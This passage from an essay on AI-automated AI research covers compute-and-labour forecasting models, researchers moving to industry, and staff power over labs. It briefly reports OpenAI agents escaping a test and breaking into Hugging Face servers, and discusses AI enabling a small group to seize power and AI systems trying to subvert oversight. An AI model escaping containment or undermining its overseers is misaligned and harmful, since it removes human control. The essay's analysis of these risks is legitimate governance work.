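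In the main estimate, Davidson assumed that tenfold more effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) would make researchers' progress four times as fast. Davidson also checked this figure by combining the *AI 2027* survey with an estimate of how much ability extra compute adds. Greenblatt's guess for the latter, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, is about 1.2 standard deviations of human professional ability for each tenfold increase. The check gave a figure of 2.2, and Davidson acknowledged that the main estimate might have given too much weight to ability.

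The first version of the check gave only about 1.5 because it used the survey's 2.5-fold figure instead of 6.25. The 2.5-fold figure compares top researchers with an actual laboratory, which already has some of them, while the 6.25-fold figure compares them with median researchers. The mistake is easy to make, and it shows how much a forecast can depend on whether "the human level" means a typical researcher or the laboratory as it is.

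### Limits from experiment compute

Even excellent researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Greenblatt's formula for the speed of AI research, given in an appendix to the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's fourfold figure, is

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour is serial labour acceleration and compute is experiment compute, both relative to today. The exponents add up to 1 because if everyone worked twice as fast and also had twice the computing power, research would go twice as fast. With compute fixed, a fourfold labour acceleration gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which better research doesn't speed up in this calculation. Overall progress then speeds up by a factor of ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, which is where the 1.75 mentioned earlier comes from.

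Greenblatt considers any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling overall progress would require a 3.7-fold labour acceleration at an exponent of 0.7 and a 21-fold acceleration at 0.3. Anthropic's estimate of about fortyfold would require an exponent of roughly 0.25. Greenblatt also thinks the formula might not hold for increases of more than about thirtyfold.

Unequal ability affects this formula only through the labour term, so the aggregation problem matters here too. If AI mainly helps the top 10% in the earlier example, the laboratory's labour rises 1.9-fold and overall progress becomes 28% faster, but a forecaster who used the median answer of 1.2 would predict 7%. If AI mainly helps everyone else, overall progress becomes 39% faster, but a forecaster who used the median answer of 3 would predict 55%.

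METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model built by Kwa with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa's model gives labour a share of between 12% and 35%, much smaller than Greenblatt's. Part of the difference arises because Greenblatt's labour term is the speed at which people work, while Kwa's is closer to the number of people. In the AI Futures Model, quadrupling the amount of coding labour has about the same effect as doubling its speed. If the same applies to research labour generally, Greenblatt's exponent for the number of people is about 0.28, which is within Kwa's range.

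The AI Futures Model also makes labour and compute slightly harder to substitute for each other than Greenblatt's formula does, so that unlimited labour with fixed compute can't produce unlimited progress. This hardly matters for moderate changes. If labour and compute have equal weight, ten times as much effective labour raises throughput 2.9-fold in the AI Futures Model and 3.2-fold in a formula like Greenblatt's, while a thousand times as much raises it 13-fold and 32-fold respectively. Forecasters know little about the effects of such large increases, and the project's forecasters gave a range of 2-fold to 201-fold for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research.

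This limit does not apply to judgement, which multiplies throughput instead of feeding into it. *TastyBench*, a proposed test of research judgement, calls it a "compute efficiency multiplier", since a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. In the equal-weight example, a tenfold increase in effective labour adds less than replacing median judgement with that of the best researcher in a thousand. Differences in judgement therefore matter more as AI makes labour cheap.

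Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports estimates that five current or former researchers at leading AI companies made in March 2024. They imagined their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, with no extra computing power for experiments. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint.

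Their range is compatible with Greenblatt's formula. If 30 copies are worth √30 times as much as one, the copies' total labour acceleration is 30 × √30, or 164. Under the formula, research is then 17 times as fast and overall progress 11 times as fast, although Greenblatt trusts the formula only for accelerations well below 164.

The five researchers disagreed about how much it would help to choose experiments better. One thought that many people are already excellent at this, and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can learn from past experiments. Another thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, and that the AI copies might pick more of the best ones. If α = 2, the best 10% of experiments produce 32% of the total value, so a laboratory that ran only those would get 3.2 times as much value per experiment, but it would have to recognise them in advance.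 One researcher also suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies already run. If so, better selection would mostly save the computing power now spent on the others.

Small experiments may be less constrained, because writing the code often takes longer than running it. Laboratories could run many more of them once coding takes less time. However, small experiments could lead a laboratory to reject techniques that work only at large scale.

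### Picking the low apples

All the models so far assume that more or better labour keeps helping, if only a little. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. An AI agent can pick only those below a certain height, while people can reach them all. The share of improvements still left to find is

λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

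where λ is the share within the agent's reach, h is human effort multiplied by how fast people find improvements, and a is the same for agents. Agents reduce only the first term.

Suppose 40% of the improvements are within the agent's reach (λ = 0.4), and one run of the agent has a = 2. The first run finds 35% of all the improvements. A second run finds another 5%, and further runs can't bring the total above 40%. If a person working alone finds about a tenth of the remaining improvements each month, the first run is worth 4.2 months of that person's work, but two runs together are worth only 5.0 months.

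Extra workers of equal quality therefore soon add little, which is very different from Davidson's conversion. An estimate such as "this agent is worth a month of a researcher's time" therefore can't be multiplied by the number of agents. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 were worth between a week and a month of professional work on a well-studied optimisation problem.

The evidence includes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One human idea, a new training method called Muon, cut training time by 21%, while two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Separately, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent try about 700 changes over two days. It found roughly 20 that worked, which together made training about 11% faster.

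The TasteVal results suggest that newer AI models can make improvements that earlier ones could not. The apple-picking model allows for this, since each generation of AI brings more improvements within reach. It predicts a series of jumps with diminishing returns after each, whereas most other models predict a lasting increase in the speed of progress. Frequent releases would make the jumps hard to see in the overall trend.

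Mathematics may offer an example. Before OpenAI's October results, the mathematician Terence Tao compared AI systems to machines that could jump two metres and had already cleared the lowest walls. He thought that after the next big advance, perhaps "a few more will be breached". OpenAI's model then solved or made progress on 372 problems at once. That fits a jump, but a much bigger one than Tao suggested, and it means many problems were just above the old models' reach.

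Whether AI could keep improving itself without people also depends on how many improvements lie just beyond its current reach. Suppose a new generation of AI has a slightly greater reach than the last. If the additional improvements it finds extend the next generation's reach by more than that amount, progress sustains itself. If they extend it by less, each step is smaller than the one before, and progress stalls until people find a deeper improvement.

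The model leaves out experiment compute, has agents search at random instead of directing their attention, and covers AI that works alone but not AI that speeds people up. It also gives every human the same reach, so it can't directly show the effects of unequal ability.

A small extension to these models can distinguish a star who finds improvements others can't from one who only works faster. Suppose median researchers can eventually find 70% of the possible improvements and a star can find 80%. Fifty median researchers will get close to 70%, but only the star can find the additional 10%, much as in Epoch AI's explanation of superstar pay. If the star is instead four times as fast but finds only the same 70%, a few more colleagues or a cheap AI agent would do just as well. Timed tests of programmers measure mostly speed, and publication counts combine speed with the ability to find what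 others can't, so we can't tell from either which kind of star AI laboratories have.

### What a heavier tail would change

The table shows how much AI raises a laboratory's mean judgement under the AI Futures Model's rule, for three spreads of judgement among the researchers. Each figure is a multiple of the mean without AI.

| AI's judgement matches | σ = 0.42 (the original model) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
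|---|---|---|---|
| The 10th percentile | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| The median | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| The 90th percentile | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| The best in a thousand | 3.4 | 13 | 65 |

AI with median judgement adds little, however widely researchers vary in ability. The effect of AI that matches the best researcher depends very strongly on that spread. If the distribution of ability has a heavy tail, most of the gain comes very late, and a laboratory tracking its overall pace might notice almost nothing until shortly before AI overtook its top staff.

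The spread in publication or citation records isn't a direct measure of the spread in ability, however. In the physicists' careers, the impact of individual papers had a σ of about 1.07, which would imply a fifteenfold gain from matching the best in a thousand. Most of that variation was luck, which a copy of a successful physicist wouldn't inherit. The lasting differences between physicists alone imply a 3.7-fold gain, close to the AI Futures Model's figure, so a mild spread seems reasonable for individual judgement. The larger uncertainty is how much influence a laboratory gives the people with the best judgement.

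A heavier tail of ability would affect forecasts of when AI automates most research much less than forecasts of what happens afterwards. Kwa's simpler model has no separate term for judgement, so Kwa uses it to predict when AI will be able to do the research, not how fast progress will be once AI chooses experiments better than any person can. The model multiplies human labour by 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, so 50% automation doubles labour and 99% multiplies it by 100. Even without that term, METR reports that the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032 and that most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035.

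## Who controls AI research if talent is concentrated or replaced

Staff have power over an employer that would lose a lot if they left. The five hypothetical researchers from the start, who produce 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 units a year, can illustrate how AI might change that. The table shows how much output their laboratory would lose if they left and it used AI in their place. The AI in the second row can only assist people, so it produces nothing by itself.

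| What AI can do | Total output | Lost if the top researcher leaves | Lost if all five leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 60% | 100% |
| Multiply people's output by 1, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 | 49 | 73% | 100% |
| Work worth 3 units per seat | 25 | 36% | 40% |
| Work worth 12 units per seat | 60 | 0% | 0% |

If AI multiplies the output of the best researchers, they gain power, and so do the companies that can afford them. If it helps the median researcher by doing ordinary work well, smaller companies, universities and poorer countries can catch up, provided they have the models and the computing power to run them. But this AI also weakens researchers' bargaining position with their employer, which in this example would keep 60% of its output if all its researchers stopped working. If AI can replace even the best researcher, power moves to whoever allocates the computing power and directs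 the AI systems.

### Young stars and large companies

Talent was moving to companies well before AI could do much research. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations, according to *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). The figure comes from a model that Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, fitted to data from nearly seven million papers.

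The two groups differ in both career stage and citations, so the factor of 100 can't be attributed to either alone. If each raised the chance of leaving tenfold, together they would raise it a hundredfold. The ratio also doesn't show how many people leave. Yearly chances of 10% and 0.1% differ by a factor of 100, as do 1% and 0.01%, but universities would lose their young stars ten times as fast in the first case.

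Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, used employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Among academics under 40, the share leaving for industry each year rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. "Industry" here covers every employer outside higher education, including hospitals, so technology companies employed fewer than 68%.

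After 2017, young academics moved more often to large, established firms, which Akcigit and colleagues define as those at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate of such moves rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate of moves to other firms stayed flat. Some of the rise may be due to Google, which turned 20 in 2018 and so began to count as established. The data also end before OpenAI and Anthropic became large employers, and both would have been too young to count as established.

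Companies seem to recruit partly on visible success. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares first-time authors whose papers were accepted at ICLR with similar authors who were rejected despite similar reviews. Acceptance raised the chance of joining one of six large technology companies by 4.5 to 6.7 percentage points in the second and third years afterwards. Acceptance near the cut-off is partly luck, so these companies are acquiring reputation as well as ability. A rival willing to look at rejected papers could probably hire good researchers for less money.

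### Know-how spreads between companies but leaves public research

Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after moving to industry, researchers wrote 64% fewer papers and received 530% more patents, relative to researchers who had moved between universities. The percentage increase in patents is so large because few academics patent anything; the chance of patenting in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points.

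Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six companies with people who took tenure-track posts. Five years later, the first group's output of AI papers had fallen by about 46% relative to the second's. They estimate that public research loses about 1,050 AI papers a year as a result, but warn that people may publish unusually fast while trying to get hired. Suppose a researcher normally writes four papers a year, writes six just before moving and then writes three a year at the company. That is half the peak rate, but only a quarter below the normal rate.

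Findings on the quality of movers' work conflict. Jurowetzki and colleagues report that it tends to become less novel and have less impact. Miserocchi and colleagues found that movers produced more highly cited AI papers but fewer highly cited papers in other areas of computer science. The two studies cover different employers and use different comparisons, which may explain the conflict. Neither can measure the value of work that companies keep secret.

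Researchers move between AI companies so often that no company can count on keeping a method to itself for long. According to Obsolete, OpenAI cofounder John Schulman left for Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, and then joined Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. In January 2026, Fortune covered defections from Thinking Machines back to OpenAI.

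Universities benefit less from this circulation because a researcher who hears about a new training method still needs enough chips to try it. Departures to industry could make room for outsiders, as the deaths of eminent life scientists did, but the outsiders in the life sciences didn't have to compete with companies that had far more equipment.

### What weaker groups need to catch up

AI has often helped most where expertise was scarce, as it did for less educated workers in Argentina and for scientists at Asian institutions who write in English. Suppose a university group has five researchers who produce 1 unit each, and a company has five who produce 12 each. An AI that let every researcher produce at least 3 units would raise the university group's output from 5 units to 15 and leave the company's at 60, so the gap would shrink from twelvefold to fourfold.

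But the company can also run AI without a researcher operating it. If it has enough computing power for another 100 copies that each produce 3 units, its output rises to 360 units, 24 times that of the university group. Raising the median researcher's productivity narrows the gap between laboratories only if they have roughly similar computing power, or if there are too few good problems for the extra copies to work on.

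Access to computing power is very unequal. Sanders and Schneier report that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025 and were expected to spend $650 billion in 2026. Even well-funded start-ups may struggle to get enough chips, according to Fortune, although they need fewer than the largest companies.

Access to models is less unequal. In late 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best public closed models by months. A poorer country can therefore use AI that was recently close to the state of the art, and no foreign company can switch it off.

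The gap between open and closed public models understates how far behind outsiders are, because companies also have unreleased models, such as the Anthropic model that appears to be stronger than Mythos. One of the main findings of *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, is that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. If open models are four months behind closed public models, and those are five months behind internal ones, a university that uses open models is nine months behind the companies' own researchers. That is a 1.7-fold disadvantage if the relevant capability doubles every year, but an eightfold one if it doubles every three months.

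### Staff as a check on management

OpenAI's employees showed how much power staff can have in November 2023, after the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. About 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman was back within days. But they used that power to protect an executive from the board that was supposed to supervise the company, so powerful staff don't always make management more accountable.

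Staff have less power when a rival company will do what they refuse to. In 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to stand with Anthropic against Pentagon demands. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that the demands concerned domestic mass surveillance and killing people without human oversight. The signatories wrote that the pressure on companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

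A larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, not an immediate pause, as The Decoder points out.

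The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A day later, the number had passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives rough estimates of the share of each lab's staff who had signed, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4% of the three combined.

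How much power 4% of the staff have depends on who they are. A random 4% would produce about 4% of the output, while the most productive 4% would produce about 23% if output is lognormal with σ = 1. Many senior researchers signed the letter, but it contained no threat to leave.

The letter also had support from management. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the letter played down the danger. Mowshowitz agreed, but thought a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. The letter is good evidence that staff and executives shared a worry, but it does little to show that staff could make executives act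 on it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026. The company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

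The three gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI brought in after its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak reported being dismissed over the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation while it was under way.

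Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, senior people at OpenAI supported this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end that access, but it did not. Wang later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. The three also deny being the source of a leak to a news site.

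Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published what its investigation found. Both may be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith. The three say their former colleagues are now afraid to disagree openly or to work closely with outsiders. If so, the dismissals, whatever the reason for them, weakened a check on management that depended on many more than three people.

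Rare expertise probably protects safety researchers from dismissal less than it protects people who make models more capable. A company that dismisses a star model-builder soon has a worse product, and a rival may have a better one, but dismissing someone who finds problems does the company little harm in the short run.

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times. It dissolved its Superalignment team, to which it had promised 20% of its computing power, after the team's leaders left in 2024, and it disbanded another safety team in February 2026, according to TNW. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had also broken up its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies. One of the Superalignment leaders, Jan Leike, now works at Anthropic. A safety researcher who leaves in protest can strengthen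 a more careful rival, but the company they leave loses an internal critic.

### When leaders no longer need many people

Open letters and resignations put pressure on a company only while it needs the people behind them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove that need. People who wanted to seize power have always needed many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse, resign or warn the public. If AI systems can do all that work and obey whoever controls them, a small group doesn't need anyone else's consent.

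*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to AI companies. If a company had far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide to build and use dangerous capabilities with few internal or external checks. The remaining staff might also lose the detailed knowledge they get from doing the work themselves. If they no longer read the code, they may not notice problems they would be willing to object to.

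Competition may prevent any one company from dominating while the leading companies have similar models. But if AI research speeds up sharply, a lead of a few months could become a large advantage, as in the nine-month example above. Competition also does little to make the companies as a group more careful. "Pacing the Frontier" gives it as the reason none of its signatories could slow down alone.

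The law is another check, though lawmakers seem unsure that it is enough. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate the pace of development. They wrote that this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. One OpenAI signatory of the July letter noted that competition law may be an obstacle for companies that agree to slow down.

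Boards can dismiss executives, but the events of 2023 at OpenAI showed that staff can overrule a board. Automation might strengthen boards by making a staff walkout less damaging, but it would equally help an executive whom the board failed to restrain. The board's legal powers matter too. According to Fortune, more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, asked two state attorneys general to intervene in a restructuring that would have freed OpenAI from its nonprofit's control.

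The objection best supported by earlier sections is that companies still need human judgement. AI is weak at choosing between untried research directions, so nobody can yet run a leading laboratory without capable people. But a laboratory may need only a few of them. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers keeps the best 50 to direct its AI systems. Those 50 each gain power, while the other 950 are left with almost none. Managers can also choose 50 people who agree with them. AI that multiplies the best researchers' output could therefore reduce the staff's overall power long before it replaces everyone.

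### Remedies and their critics

Outside evaluators have an advantage over employees because the company they examine can't fire them. Korbak and colleagues want OpenAI to honour Altman's public commitment of 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, or redact the evaluators' evidence, as Anthropic redacted METR's. Companies can object that every outsider with an employee's access is another person who might leak their methods. Evaluators also can't stop a project unless a law or contract gives them that power.

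Disclosure would help people outside the company. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including the number of researchers, how staff spend their time, how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert their work. Another is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing equipment, rather than staff. If a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff, the share is 80%. A rise to 95% might mean that AI was replacing researchers, or only that the company was running bigger experiments.

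Toner and colleagues favour more transparency because information about automated AI research now comes mostly from what companies choose to release. They found that early transparency laws didn't focus on this research. But they doubt that better data would settle the main disagreements, since experts who expect rapid acceleration and experts who expect a plateau start from different assumptions. Companies worry that disclosure would expose commercial secrets. Confidential reports to government would reduce that problem but leave the public and most researchers as uninformed as before.

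Universities could also try to keep more of their talent. Sanders and Schneier want universities to spread pay more evenly, raise junior salaries and compete on intellectual freedom. They argue that strong institutions matter more than lone geniuses, and cite evidence that larger teams write more influential papers. That evidence doesn't show that a team's best member is easy to replace, and the German departments that lost scientists after 1933 suffered for decades.

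Researchers accept about 20% less pay for industry jobs that let them publish, according to a finding Sanders and Schneier cite. Freedom to publish is unlikely to keep the highest-paid researchers in universities, however. In Akcigit and colleagues' data for 2021, the top 1% earned about $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in universities. Even after a 20% discount, the industry pay would be about four times as high. More equal pay might still help universities keep the much larger number of researchers who will never get such an offer.

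Wider access to computing power more directly addresses what universities and poorer countries lack. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that public computing could matter as much as traditional research subsidies. Swiss public institutions have built Apertus, a language model with open weights, code, data and development process. It doesn't try to compete with the largest companies' models, and critics can fairly ask whether any public project could. A $1 billion public computing fund would equal about 0.15% of what the four technology companies were expected to spend in 2026. It could pay for a lot of independent testing and many small experiments, but not for a rival to the leading laboratories.

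Open-weight models spread access more cheaply, because a university can use one without paying to train it. According to Willison (2026), Amodei argues against relying on them because people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and because authoritarian governments could overtake the United States. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. A company that restricts its models for these reasons also protects its own lead, but that doesn't make the reasons wrong. Developers can't take back weights they have released, whether from a small laboratory that depends on them or from someone who misuses them.
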